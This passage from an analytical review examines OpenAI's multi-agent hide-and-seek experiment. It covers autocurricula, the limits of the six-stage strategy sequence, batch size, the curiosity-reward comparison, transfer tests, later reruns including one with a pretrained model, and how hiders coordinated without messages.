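Leibo and colleagues apply the theory to any "unit" that adapts, including a learning agent, an ant colony or a human society. A unit can face outside (exogenous) challenges from rival units and inside (endogenous) challenges from its own members, when they compete with one another or fail to coordinate. If each team is a unit, seekers who learn to use ramps are an outside challenge for the hiders. A hider who blocks the last doorway while a teammate is still outside creates an inside challenge.

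Challenges from inside a group are more serious when members can gain by harming the group. Cancer cells harm the body by multiplying, and herders who share a pasture can each gain by grazing more animals until the grass is gone. A group can punish members who take too much, but punishing is a burden on whoever does it, so each member would rather leave it to the others. Leibo and colleagues argue that solving one such problem usually creates another, so a group could face a long sequence of challenges even without a rival.

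Hide-and-seek has little of this, because teammates all get the same reward and no hider can gain by letting the others down. Teammates only have to coordinate. A team of one does not have to do even that, so games with one hider and one seeker are a good test of how far the sequence of strategies can go when the only challenges come from outside the team.

### Why the teams did not go round in circles

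An autocurriculum can also return to old strategies instead of producing new ones, as Leibo and colleagues point out. In rock-paper-scissors, switching to the best reply each time leads back to the first move after three steps. The invented table above may contain a similar cycle. The hiders lose 10 points by locking the ramps if the seekers only chase. If the seekers gave up on ramps because the hiders always locked them, the hiders would do best to stop locking them, and ramps would start to work again.

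In the real game, this is less likely because locking usually doesn't hurt the hiders. They do it in the preparation phase, when nobody scores, so it hurts them only if it leaves too little time to build. The policy also picks actions partly at random, so some seekers will keep trying the ramps. Above all, hiders can lock the ramps and build a shelter in the same episode, whereas a player who chooses paper has to give up rock. The hiders could therefore add each new defence to the ones they already had.

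Other games do produce circles. In *JiangJun* (2023), a study of Xiangqi (Chinese chess), saved versions of a self-play program beat one another in a circle. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proves that Go contains a circle of at least 2<sup>1000</sup> strategies. In these strategies, both players use their early moves to signal which strategy they are following, and one of them then loses on purpose. Nobody trying to win would play like that, so the proof doesn't show that training will get caught in such a circle.

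The usual precaution against forgetting is to keep old opponents in training, although some forgetting is harmless. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, rediscovered several standard openings that human experts use and later dropped some of them for new variations.

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) applied this precaution in Core War, a game in which programs try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. A language model wrote and modified the programs, and in each round the experiment evolved a new program to beat all the previous winners. Over many rounds, the programs did better against human-written programs they had not faced before. Programs evolved against a single opponent were much more specialised. Together they defeated or matched 283 of 294 human-written programs, but each one beat only about 28 per cent.

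The precaution also makes the challenges more alike. The newest winner is one of about two or three opponents after two rounds, but one of about 20 after 20 rounds, so each new tactic matters less to the next program. Kumar and colleagues also found that programs from separate runs behaved more alike as the rounds went on. An arms race can therefore keep improving the players while producing fewer new kinds of play.

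### Team size and walls

OpenAI trained agents in seven versions of hide-and-seek that differed in how much changed between episodes, using the same batch size for all of them. The four results below, from *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, cover different team sizes, with and without walls.

| Agents on each team | Walls | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Randomly placed | 6 |
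| 1 | Randomly placed | 6 |
| 1 to 3 | None | 4 |
| 1 | None | 2 |

In an environment with walls, one hider and one seeker went through all six stages. The sequence therefore did not require teammates, although larger teams can divide the work. It also did not require the challenges within a team that Leibo and colleagues describe, since each side had only one member.

In arenas without walls, games with up to three agents on each team got two stages further than games with one agent on each team. A likely reason is that walls already form much of a shelter, and a lone hider in the open has little time to enclose itself.

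The number of seekers may also matter. A lone hider can keep a box between itself and a lone seeker, as hiders did in the games without walls. Two seekers can look from two sides, so a single box no longer hides anyone reliably and a closed shelter becomes more useful. Both teams grew at the same time, so these results cannot separate the two explanations.

The stage counts also depend on how long training lasted. In the main experiment, 270 million episodes passed between ramp locking and box surfing, so a version that stopped at four stages might have gone further with more training. The gap between two stages and six is harder to explain by training time.

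The seven versions show that teammates were unnecessary when there were walls. Because every version had an opposing team, the evidence on whether opponents were necessary comes from OpenAI's comparison with curiosity-driven agents and from another game.

### Batch size

Each update to the policy averages over a batch of experience from many games. OpenAI tried several batch sizes and measured how long the agents took to reach ramp locking. Above 32,000, larger batches shortened training considerably but hardly changed the number of episodes needed. With batches of 8,000 and 16,000, the agents never reached ramp locking within the episodes allowed.

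Small batches make it harder to tell a good action from a lucky one. Random error in an average shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of samples, so a batch of 8,000 has about twice the error of a batch of 32,000. Small batches also miss rare successes more often. If a useful ramp move turns up once in 10,000 samples, a batch of 32,000 contains about three on average, while most batches of 8,000 contain one or none.

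The agents with small batches played the same game for the same rewards, against opponents that were also learning, so they had an incentive to find the next tactic. They did not find it within the test's episode limit, but they might have given more episodes.

### What the value function takes in

Agents whose value function received only what they could observe never got past ramp use, even with the same amount of computing.

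The reason is probably that the benefit of locking a ramp comes long after the hider has turned away from it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a hider in a finished shelter can expect 90 points if the ramps are locked and 20 if one is loose outside. A value function that receives information about the whole arena can learn both numbers, so locking the ramp gets about 70 points of credit. A value function that receives only what the hider can observe may have no information about the ramp by then. In that case it will tend towards one estimate for both situations, perhaps 55, and locking the ramp loses most of its credit.

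The network's memory could make up for this in principle, but the network would first have to learn that the ramp was worth remembering. Ramp use is less of a problem for seekers, because a seeker that climbs into a shelter soon sees a hider.

The sequence was only partly self-generated. The theory of autocurricula requires that no designer choose the tactics or their order, and none did. But the training method supplied information that no player had during the game. Without that information, the sequence stopped at the third stage.

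### The comparison with curiosity

Rewarding agents for curiosity is another way to get them to explore without setting them tasks. OpenAI tried a simple version that counts how often an agent has been in each state and rewards it for reaching states it has seldom visited. A common formula for the reward is 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of visits, so the first visit to a state earns 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1.

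The researchers had to decide what counted as a different state. In one version, they described a state only by the positions of the boxes on the floor, so agents could reach a new state only by moving a box. In the fullest version, they used all the information that the hide-and-seek agents received. As the description grew, the agents moved objects shorter distances.

Counting the possible states suggests why. On a floor of 100 squares, three boxes can be arranged in 100<sup>3</sup>, or a million, ways if boxes can share a square. Including the agent's own position raises the total to 100 million states, and including eight directions it might face raises it to 800 million. The agent can then reach a new state, and earn the reward for novelty, just by taking a step or turning round, which is much easier than dragging a box.

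OpenAI reported that the curious agents moved objects around with no obvious purpose, while the hide-and-seek agents built shelters. The company concluded that as environments grow larger and more complex, competition would be better than curiosity at producing skills relevant to people.

The comparison supports a narrower conclusion because the curious agents had a different reward as well as no opponents. Their reward did not favor a closed shelter over a random pile of boxes. An agent rewarded for staying out of sight has a reason to build a shelter even if its opponents never improve. To isolate the effect of rivalry, researchers would have to keep the hide-and-seek reward and replace the learning opponents with ones that do not change.

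The setup also differed in smaller ways. The researchers limited the starting positions to a quarter of the play area, and the version with the fullest description had a different number of agents. The number of agents, rather than the longer description, may explain some of the drop in object movement. The comparison still shows that this kind of curiosity depends heavily on someone choosing the right description in advance. The hide-and-seek agents used the boxes even though they received the full description.

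### Opponents that do not learn

Hill (2025), in *Co-Evolving Complexity*, used a much smaller game to run a kind of control that the hide-and-seek experiment lacks. An attacker sends units down a ten-lane board, and four defenders try to survive by shooting them. Both sides learn with PPO for 500 episodes. For the control, Hill trained each side against an opponent that always acted at random, and measured the share of episodes in which each of four tactics appeared, averaged over 100 runs.

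| Tactic | Both sides learn | Opponent acts at random |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders spread across the lanes | 92.6% | 13.2% |
| Defenders gather in one lane | 81.4% | 9.3% |
| Attacker sends units down both sides | 94.0% | 13.7% |
| Attacker sends two units in a row down one lane | 98.2% | 21.2% |

The defenders' results are more convincing. Defenders survived an average of 216 steps against random attacks, compared with 83 against a learning attacker. This gave them more time to use the tactics, but they seldom did because simple play was enough.

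The attacker's results exaggerate the difference, because it beat random defenders in only 14 steps on average and had little time to do anything elaborate. When the defenders learned too, it attacked down both sides 4.85 times per episode, compared with 0.184 times against random defenders. That is about 26 times as often per episode but only about 4.4 times as often per step, which is still a large difference.

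Hill's experiment shows that agents develop some tactics against a good opponent that they don't develop against a hopeless one. It doesn't establish Hill's conclusion that both sides have to keep adapting, because Hill did not test a fixed but skilful opponent, which might have led to some of the same tactics. In principle, opponents that improve are clearly better for producing a long sequence of strategies like the one in hide-and-seek. For example, seekers that always brought ramps could teach the hiders to lock the ramps, but would give them no reason to lock every box.

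### Why the sequence stopped at six

OpenAI's researchers thought that the number of possible strategies in their world was inherently limited and that agents would probably not get beyond six. This is plausible, but they had previously expected the sequence to end at four.

The rules are one reason to think they were right the second time. If the hiders lock every box and ramp, the seekers cannot move anything for the rest of the episode. They can only walk, look and climb, so any seventh strategy would have to use one of these actions or exploit another flaw in the simulator. Small teams of hiders often fail to lock everything in time, so both sides can still improve, but mostly by getting faster.

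A sequence can also stop while better strategies are still available. Dharna, Lu and Clune point out in *Foundation Model Self-Play* (2025) that ordinary self-play rewards only winning, so agents explore only what soon helps them win and can get stuck in a local optimum. Learning can also stall if one side loses whatever it does. The variation between episodes probably helped prevent this in hide-and-seek, because the seekers had a better chance in some layouts than in others.

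Their remedy is to search for novelty as well as success. A language model writes programs that play each side of a chase game, and one version of the method adds a new program to its collection if it differs enough from those already there. If the new program is too similar to an existing one, the method keeps only the better of the two. This version outperformed strong strategies designed by people, but so did a simpler version that only searched for improvements to the current program. Searching for variety is not always necessary to find good play, though it does guard against settling on one approach too early.

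In *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin, Leibo and colleagues (2024) cite hide-and-seek as a success for arms races but argue more generally that arms races alone produce limited innovation. Agents keep learning only while they meet new situations. In a two-player zero-sum game, they argue, the range of useful strategies shrinks as the players improve, until the players meet nothing new and only a small set of strategies remains, each of which beats some and loses to others. Innovation that keeps building on itself would need something more, such as relationships in which both sides can gain, or a culture that passes on what earlier generations learned.

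Their evidence is the "spinning top" work by Czarnecki and colleagues, who compared strategies in real games such as Connect Four, tic-tac-toe and Go on a small board. They sampled about 1,000 players per game, mostly by running search programs at different strengths. To find the best group of strategies, they calculated an equilibrium and took every strategy it used. They then removed this group and repeated the calculation on the rest. A large group means many styles of play coexist at about the same level of skill. The groups were largest at middling skill and shrank as skill rose further, which gives the shape of a spinning top.

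The evidence supports the claim for many games that people play, but not for two-player zero-sum games in general. Czarnecki and colleagues also tested Blotto, a game from game theory in which two players divide their forces among several battlefields. It is also zero-sum, but its groups kept growing as skill increased. The narrowing therefore depends on the particular game, not on opposed interests alone.

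Hide-and-seek may also not be one of the games in which the variety of strategies narrows as players improve. Czarnecki and colleagues studied games in which both players have the same options, or which they could make equal by letting each player take both sides in turn. Hide-and-seek could be treated this way if each policy played once as hiders and once as seekers. But nobody in these studies measured how many styles of play coexist at each level of skill in hide-and-seek, and the fact that new strategies stopped appearing does not show that the variety narrows.

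Even in a game where the range of strategies narrows as play improves, the highest level of play may be far off. In Go, a two-player zero-sum game, self-play kept finding new ideas well beyond the level of the best human players. We can infer from such a limit that new strategies will eventually run out, but not whether that will happen after six or six thousand.

Mutual gains would not necessarily keep innovation going either. Games in which both sides can gain also have equilibria, where agents have no incentive to change. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues accept that social relationships can get stuck in this way, so they want to combine several sources of novelty.

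Hide-and-seek fits their conclusion that an arms race can run out of new tactics, but it gives little support to their explanation. New strategies may have stopped appearing because the teams' interests were opposed, or because the arena contained only boxes, ramps and walls that agents could push, climb or lock. Adding new kinds of objects while keeping the same rewards would help to separate these explanations, since any new strategies that followed would point to the arena as the limit.

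## Whether the tactics carry over to other tasks, team sizes and learners

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, OpenAI's researchers gave trained agents five new tasks to test whether hide-and-seek had taught them anything useful outside the game. They also changed the numbers of hiders, ramps and boxes in the game and added food for the hiders. The agents coped well with small changes to the game, but their training helped only modestly with the new tasks. Other groups have since rerun the game with different training methods, with flying agents and with a pretrained model. They reproduced up to four of the six stages, and none reported box surfing.

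### The five transfer tests

In a transfer test, an agent that has trained on one task trains further on another, and researchers compare it with agents that lack the earlier training. OpenAI used two baselines for comparison, an untrained network and one that had trained with the curiosity reward for reaching rarely visited states. In all five tests, the actions are the same as in hide-and-seek and the objects are similar.

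| Test | Task | Effect of hide-and-seek training |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes go left or right behind walls, then predict how many went left | Slightly worse than curiosity training |
| Lock and return | Find a box among six rooms, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both baselines |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an unknown order, using ramps to cross between three rooms without doors | Slightly better than both baselines |
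| Construction from blueprint | Put a box on each of one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both baselines |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder with eight boxes | Same final reward as an untrained network, but slightly slower learning |

Object counting differs from the other tasks because the agent cannot act and its network is frozen. The researchers trained a small classifier to predict the answer, from zero to six, from the agent's memory. If each box is equally likely to go either way, always answering "three" is right 20 times in 64, or about 31 per cent of the time. The classifier can do better only if the agent's memory already holds information about boxes that are out of sight.

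Two of the tests depend on memory in a more practical way. In lock and return, the agent gets 5 points for locking the box and then 1 point for every step it spends back at its starting point, so it has to remember where it began. In sequential lock, the four boxes can be locked only in a certain order, which the agent must find by trial and error. An agent that picks at random among the unlocked boxes needs 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 attempts on average. If it remembers which boxes have just failed, it needs 2.5 + 2 + 1.5 + 1 = 7.

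Hide-and-seek training helped on three of the five tests, but the differences were small. The researchers ran each method only three times, or six times for construction from blueprint, where results varied more, so no single small difference is strong evidence. The comparison with curiosity was also slightly uneven. Only sequential lock includes ramps, so for the other four tests the researchers removed the ramps from the arena where the curious agents trained, which made those agents' surroundings closer to the tests.

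### Why learning to build shelters did not help

Surprisingly, hiders learned the shelter construction task no better than a network trained from scratch, even though they had built shelters in many millions of games.

The researchers' explanation is that the agents' skills are "entangled". What the network has learned about dragging a box into a gap is mixed up with what it has learned about seekers, walls and the time left to prepare, so it has no separate box-dragging skill to apply to a new purpose. They distinguish skills from learned features, such as a useful internal description of where objects are. They suggest that features carried over and produced the gains on three tests, while doing better on the other two would have required reusing whole skills.

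This is a conjecture, and the design of the tests may have contributed to the result. Before each test, the researchers replaced the last layer of the policy network with a random one. An agent therefore kept most of its internal description of the world but had to relearn how to turn it into actions, so the tests favoured the transfer of learned features over learned skills.

The tests also have no preparation phase, so the researchers set the inputs that describe it to zero. In hide-and-seek, zero preparation time left means the seekers are free to move and the hiders should already be inside. The start of the shelter test may therefore have looked to an agent like a situation in which it should stay put.

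The test also differs from the game in its task and reward. A hider builds around itself, often against existing walls, whereas the test requires a shelter around a cylinder in an empty room. The simulator sends 100 rays from the outer walls towards the cylinder, and at each step the agent loses 0.001 points for every ray that reaches the cylinder. If the cylinder is fully exposed, the agent loses 0.1 points per step, or 15 over the 150 steps. Each ray that a box blocks reduces the loss, whereas a half-built shelter in hide-and-seek may earn nothing. An untrained agent in the test therefore gets guidance from its first useful push, so earlier building experience helps less.

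### Results by stage

The researchers repeated the tests with policies from each of the six stages. A policy from the running and chasing stage, before any tool use, did about as well on the two construction tests as policies from the later stages. If learning to build had produced a general building skill, the later policies should have done better. This result is stronger evidence against a transferable building skill than the comparison with an untrained network, because all six policies came from the same game.

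Scores on lock and return, a test of memory for places, rose with every stage, and the final policy did 20 per cent better than the one from the first stage. This makes sense because the later strategies involve longer sequences of movements around the arena.

In object counting, by contrast, policies from the running and chasing stage did extremely well, much better than all the baselines, but later policies lost the ability. A chase may reward this ability because agents constantly need to keep track of opponents who have gone behind a wall. This matters less once hiders spend most of the game in locked shelters. *Visual Hide and Seek* (2019), a study of hiders that learned from images, similarly reports that hiders with a handicap learned rich features of their surroundings, while hiders that were too strong did not need them.

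The count of three successes out of five therefore depends on which policy one tests. A policy can also become better at hide-and-seek while becoming less useful for other tasks, so further stages would not necessarily have produced generally more capable agents.

All five tests involve a single agent, so the researchers had to fill in the inputs for other players with zeros. An agent that worked well with teammates could get the same scores as one that ignored them, and agents that treated opponents very differently could also score the same. The tests therefore cannot show whether teamwork carries over to a new task, or whether the agents would treat a new opponent as they treated the seekers.

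### More hiders, ramps and boxes

OpenAI tested larger teams in the original game. Agents that had trained with one to three hiders played games with four to six, without further training. The hiders' average reward fell only gradually. It also fell gradually with three or four ramps instead of two, and barely fell with more boxes than in training.

The hiders' average reward inevitably falls somewhat as their number grows, because a seeker needs to see only one of them. Suppose each hider stays out of sight 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Three hiders are then all hidden 86 per cent of the time, and six are all hidden 74 per cent. The average reward per scored step falls from 0.71 to 0.47, even though each hider hides as well as before. The real figures would differ because hiders who share a shelter are not independent. Still, a gradual fall does not show that the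 agents became confused.

The network already handles changing numbers of objects and players. The rest of the game stays the same, including the hiders' reward and opponents, and they can use the same tactics. The result shows that the policy had not just memorised how to play with particular numbers of players and objects, but it does not show how the extra hiders contributed. A fourth hider who followed the others into the shelter would produce the same score as one who fetched a box.

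### Shelters around food

OpenAI also tested whether hiders would build in a particular place if they had a reason to. In one version, it put five food pellets near the centre of the arena. Each pellet could give the hiders 1 point per step, so food could be worth up to five times as much as hiding. But hiders could eat only after the preparation phase, and only if they were close to the food and no seeker could see any of them, so running into the open to eat would earn nothing.

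In the version of the game with food, the hiders learned to build their shelter around it. The tactics appeared in the same order as in the first four stages of the main game. Hiders ate less as the seekers got better at chasing and more once they could build shelters. The amount they ate levelled off when seekers learned to use ramps and rose again when hiders learned to defend against them.

A harder version had one piece of food that disappeared when a hider came close and reappeared elsewhere in a central square. Three hiders and two seekers played in an otherwise empty arena with eight elongated boxes. The hiders had to enclose the whole square to keep eating, and whether they did depended on the size of the square.

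| Side of the food square, as a share of the arena's side | What the hiders learned | Training needed |
|---|---|---|
| One sixth | A shelter around the whole square | 15 billion samples |
| One fifth | A shelter around the whole square | 45 billion samples |
| One quarter | A small shelter for themselves, ignoring the food | Not applicable |

Making the square 20 per cent wider tripled the training needed, and making it another 25 per cent wider ended the behaviour. One likely reason is that a large enclosure with a gap may hide nobody, while a small shelter is quick to build and reliably earns the reward for hiding. Hiders that have learned to build small shelters would have to give up some of that reward while learning to build larger ones. The eight boxes may also have been too few, or the preparation phase too short, to enclose the largest square reliably.

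These agents trained in the new versions, so the results are not evidence of transfer. They do show that the same training method also produces shelters under other rewards, though the shelters differ. In another version, hiders had to guard food from the seekers and learned to restrain the seekers instead of enclosing the food.

### Reruns with reinforcement learning

When OpenAI gave each agent its own policy network, instead of having all hiders and seekers share one, the agents still went through all six stages but needed more experience. A simpler network without self-attention also needed more episodes to reach ramp locking, though it took slightly less time because each calculation took less compute.

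The sequence is less reliable than OpenAI's three main training runs suggest. In the enlarged quadrant world of Kanitscheider and Edwards, only a quarter of the ordinary runs reached the defence against ramps. The researchers tried several ways of choosing better starting positions. When they favoured games in which two separately trained value functions disagreed, 89 per cent of runs reached that stage, compared with only 36 per cent when they favoured games in which two policies disagreed. They suggest that disagreement about value is easier to detect because a new tactic changes the expected reward in most situations, but changes the best action only at a few moments, such as when an agent picks up a ramp.

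The rerun by Mei and colleagues is the closest to the original because it kept teams of one to three on each side. Each batch contained 320,000 steps, and none of the other training systems they tried could handle the task at that scale. In the larger arena, doubling the hardware to over 15,000 processor cores halved the time to reach ramp locking in one configuration but made little difference in another.

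Chen and colleagues halved the amount of play needed to reach the fourth stage, but in a much easier game. It had fewer agents and objects, and every agent had full information about the arena, including anything behind walls, so hiders never had to remember where the ramp was.

In a separate test, OpenAI trained a single seeker to use a ramp against a hider whose policy did not change. It favoured starting positions with the ramp right beside the wall and the agents beside the ramp. OpenAI's method did about as well as one designed for tasks without a learning opponent. This suggests that a seeker can learn to use a ramp without an opponent that keeps improving, if someone chooses helpful starting positions. In the original game, competition gave seekers a reason to learn to use ramps, and the hiders created the barriers for them to climb.

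### A version with flying agents

In *Replication of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (2023), Kamal, Niazi and Afzal let the agents fly. Ramps would have been pointless, so the environment had none. Its rooms had windows and doors that hiders could block with movable objects. The agents learned to chase and to build shelters. The researchers also count flying in through a window as ramp use, which is a loose description because the seeker uses no tool.

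They report that shelters appeared after 2.3 million steps, compared with 25 million in OpenAI's experiment. But OpenAI's figure is in episodes, and 25 million episodes are 6 billion steps. Measured in steps, the gap is about 2,600 to one, far larger than they say.

That ratio is still a poor measure of how efficiently the agents learned, because they had much more help. Hiders earned a reward for each door or window they closed. They also trained on four levels of increasing difficulty, with one object for each opening. Hiders trained without these levels learned only to run away, but they trained for just 3.3 million steps, a tiny fraction of what OpenAI's hiders needed.

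The setup also made a counter-tactic unlikely, because an episode ended as soon as the hiders finished a shelter, leaving seekers no time to look for a way in. When Kamal and colleagues trained seekers against hiders who could build, the seekers' reward dropped sharply. The experiment reproduces two behaviours, but its designers supplied much of the pressure that came from opponents in OpenAI's experiment.

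Some agents again exploited the simulator. Seekers passed through walls by hitting them fast enough, and hiders wedged themselves into corners to avoid the collision penalty.

### Pretrained agents

*AgentGarten*, published in October 2026, changed the learner most. Its agents used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a pretrained model, and acted by writing short Python programs. Each round had five games. Hiders and seekers kept separate collections of notes, which started empty.

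Hiders were building shelters by round 4 (within 20 games), and seekers were using ramps to cross walls by round 10 (within 50 games). In one game, a seeker's first jump fell short, so it moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again.

The comparable figures for OpenAI's agents are about 25 million and 100 million episodes. *AgentGarten* cautions that these numbers do not give a direct ratio of learning efficiency, because its pretrained agents started with general knowledge of tools and space and OpenAI's started with none. OpenAI's agents, however, received exact positions, which the pretrained agents had to work out from images. The paper's abstract still compares 4 rounds with millions and describes the difference as a "substantial gain in learning efficiency", which is hard to reconcile with this warning.

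The 2019 experiment is famous, so the model's training data may well have included descriptions of it. Even an agent that started with empty notes could already have known that hiders can block doors and seekers can use ramps to climb in. The result is good evidence that a pretrained agent can carry out these tactics in an unfamiliar simulator, but weaker evidence that it invented them.

The game was also one against one, with the hider preparing the scene before the seeker's turn, so the experiment provides no evidence about teamwork in hide-and-seek. The same procedure worked with pairs in two other simulated worlds. Two drivers swapped ends of a one-lane bridge in 71 seconds in the first round and 41 in the fourth. Two dogs penned three of four sheep in the first round and all four in each later round. Each round had only one episode. The agents had separate notes for each world, so these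 pairs did not benefit from anything learned in hide-and-seek.

### How far the reruns got

| Rerun | Hiders against seekers | Last tactic reported |
|---|---|---|
| Kanitscheider and Edwards | 2 against 2 | Pulling the ramp into the room |
| Mei and colleagues | 1–3 against 1–3 | Ramp locking |
| Chen and colleagues | 2 against 1 | Ramp locking, or taking the ramp into the room |
| Kamal and colleagues | 1–2 against 1–4 | Shelter building |
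| *AgentGarten* | 1 against 1 | Ramp use |

The first four stages are therefore well supported, though the evidence is less independent than it looks. All three reruns that reached a defence against ramps share an author with the original paper. Ingmar Kanitscheider worked on one and Yi Wu on the other two. The two reruns by unrelated groups stopped at an earlier stage, and both changed the game considerably.

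The evidence for box surfing and box locking comes from OpenAI's own work. Some of the reruns could not have produced these tactics, since the quadrant worlds are small and the flying agents had no ramps. Mei and colleagues used the right game but measured progress only up to ramp locking, and in OpenAI's experiment box surfing appeared 270 million episodes after that.

Simulation time is no longer much of an obstacle. At the speed Shacklett and colleagues achieved, simulating the roughly 110 billion steps up to box locking would take about 16 hours, excluding learning time.

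No one appears to have rerun the experiment with full teams in 2025 or 2026. *A High-Throughput Compute-Efficient POMDP Hide-And-Seek-Engine (HASE) for Multi-Agent Operations* (2026) describes the closest recent work, a simulator that supports up to 20 seekers, who can cooperate or act independently. The hiders can stay still, move at random or try to evade the seekers. The simulator's intended uses include search and rescue and wildlife surveys, where the main problem is dividing up the search area.

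## How teammates divided the work

Hiders could not send one another messages, and each acted only on its own observations and memory. They still learned to carry different boxes to the same building site. The team reward gave them a reason to do this, and some features of the training made it easier to learn.

### What each team's task requires

Hiders earn +1 at each step if the whole team is out of sight and −1 if any member is seen. If each hider is out of sight with probability 0.9 at any step, independently of the others, a team of *n* hiders earns +1 with probability 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>. Its expected reward per step is therefore 2 × 0.9<sup>*n*</sup> − 1.

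| Hiders | Chance that all are hidden | Expected reward per step | Over 144 scored steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 115 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 89 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 66 |

Each member of a team of three earns only 57 per cent as much as an equally skilled lone hider.

This gives a hider a strong reason to shelter an exposed teammate. Suppose two hiders each have a 0.9 probability of being out of sight and the third has a probability of 0.5. The team's expected reward is −0.19 per step. If one of the first two makes certain it stays out of sight, the expected reward rises by 0.09. If it instead raises the third hider's probability to 0.9, the expected reward rises by 0.65, about seven times as much. The helper gets the full increase because every hider receives the same reward.

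In general, raising one hider's chance of staying hidden by Δ increases the team's expected reward by 2Δ times the product of the other hiders' chances. If one hider is in full view, that product is zero for each of the others, so they gain nothing by hiding better until somebody covers the exposed hider.

A shared shelter also removes the disadvantage of a larger team, because the hiders' chances of being seen are no longer independent. If three hiders share a shelter that fails one step in ten, they receive an average reward of 0.80 per step, the same as a lone hider would. If they used three separate shelters that each failed independently at that rate, they would average 0.46 and would probably need more boxes.

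Seekers are in the opposite position because they need only one sighting. If each seeker has a hider in view with probability 0.3, independently of the others, a lone seeker succeeds 30 per cent of the time, a team of two 51 per cent and a team of three 66 per cent. Two seekers who follow each other see much the same things, so their joint chance stays close to 30 per cent, and they do better to search different places. A seeker also adds nothing while a teammate has a hider in view, so the better its teammates get, the less training rewards it for improving. The evidence on how agents divided the work comes from the hiders.

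### How one reward trains several agents

Teammates receive the same reward regardless of which of them earned it. Suppose one hider pushes a box into the last open doorway while another walks in circles in a corner. The value function's input covers the whole arena, so its estimate of future reward jumps for both of them. Training then makes both the push and the circling more likely.

The mistaken credit mostly averages out over a large batch, because in other games a hider walks in circles while the doorway stays open, and the estimate does not rise. Circling therefore gets little credit on average, far less than blocking a doorway. But teammates still add noise to each hider's credit. If three hiders affect the reward equally and independently, two thirds of the variation in each one's credit comes from the other two. This noise may be another reason the agents needed such large batches.

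Through the same averaging, a hider can learn to respond to teammates it can see. Going to the left-hand box brings more reward when a teammate is heading for the right-hand box than when both are heading for the left-hand one.

An agent can also learn what its teammates have done by looking at the boxes. When it sees a box, it is also told whether the box is locked and whether its own team locked it. A hider that finds a box its team has locked can look for another, even if it never saw the teammate who locked it. This can partly make up for the lack of messages between teammates.

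### Different boxes, one site

According to *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, the hiders bring separate boxes to the site where they build. They have to choose different boxes but the same site, which is difficult for identical agents.

Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, call this difficulty the symmetry trap. They prove that if *N* agents choose independently among *K* targets with the same probabilities, the chance that they all choose different targets is at most

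(1 − 1/*K*)(1 − 2/*K*) … (1 − (*N* − 1)/*K*)

For two hiders choosing between two ramps, the limit on how often they pick different ones is 50 per cent. For three hiders choosing among boxes, it is 69 per cent with nine boxes and 22 per cent with three. The agents reach these limits only by choosing completely at random, which would make it hard to agree on where to build. Three hiders choosing this way among nine sites would all pick the same one only once in 81 attempts, on average.

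Yuan and colleagues tested the problem with copies of a language model that acted at the same time and could not communicate. Two agents had ten steps to collect eight balls. In one version, a ball counted only if exactly one agent selected it. When the model always gave its most likely answer, the pair never finished a game. Labelling one agent "Leader" and the other "Follower" did not help, because the labels did not specify which balls each agent should collect. Both agents kept choosing the same ball and, after each collision, switching to the same new one.

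Asking each agent to predict its partner's choice helped in this version, but the predictions were right only about 30 per cent of the time. They were over 90 per cent accurate when both agents had to select the same ball, which the agents could manage without predictions. The researchers then had each agent work out from the scene whether the team should split up or act together, and take the share that its label implied. This made the labels useful by giving the agents a common way to turn them into shares, and success across all versions of the task rose from 71.1 per cent with prediction to 99.6 per cent.

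Hiders have no such labels, but they start in different places and see different things, so a shared rule as simple as taking the nearest free box would usually send them to different boxes. Training can produce such a rule over millions of games, whereas the language models had to work one out on the spot. The limit on identical choices therefore does not apply to hiders once their observations differ, but the limit helps explain why those differences matter.

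### Passing a box

In the quadrant world, where the boxes start inside the room, one hider sometimes passes a box to another. The passing hider gets no reward for the pass itself and benefits only if it helps the team close the doorway sooner or more reliably.

When one hider passes a box to another, it is better evidence of coordination than when they carry separate boxes, because the success of the first hider's action depends on what the second does next. But the first hider may have dropped the box for some other reason, and the second may have just taken the nearest free one. To tell the difference, researchers could remove the second hider and check whether the first still leaves the box in the same place. One example also doesn't show how often hiders pass boxes.

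### How many boxes each team locked

The main quantitative evidence is the number of boxes that teams of different sizes lock. Teams of two lock 25 per cent more boxes than a lone hider does, and teams of three lock 36 per cent more. On average, each hider therefore locks about 63 per cent as many boxes as a lone hider in a team of two, and about 45 per cent as many in a team of three.

| Hiders | Boxes locked (lone hider = 1) | Boxes per hider |
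|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 1.36 | 0.45 |

Each member of a team of three therefore locks less than half as many boxes as a lone hider. The limited supply of boxes could by itself explain most of this fall, even if larger teams work well, because each episode has only three to nine boxes. Suppose each number of boxes is equally common and a lone hider has time to lock at most five. It would lock 4.6 on average, while a team that locked every box would average 6, only 31 per cent more, whether it had two members or ten.

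The fall is somewhat more surprising because every team has the same two ramps to deal with, so a second hider should leave the team more time for boxes. But hiders may get in one another's way or go after the same box. They may also stop once they have enough boxes for a shelter, at least before seekers learn to surf. The totals are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

These figures also do not establish that the hiders coordinated. If nine boxes were available and each hider independently locked five at random, two hiders would lock 7.2 different boxes on average and three would lock 8.2. These increases of 44 and 64 per cent are larger than the real ones, though the comparison is approximate because the real figures are averages over episodes with different numbers of boxes. Data on how often two hiders went after the same box, and whether they did so less often as training went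 on, would be more informative.

A lone hider can lock both ramps and build a shelter, so extra hiders mainly save time.

### What made coordination easier to learn

The agents share one policy network, so in a game with three hiders and three seekers, the network trains on six agents' experience at every step, whereas separate networks would each train on only one agent's. When the shared network learns a useful rule about which box to take, every hider follows it from the next update onwards.

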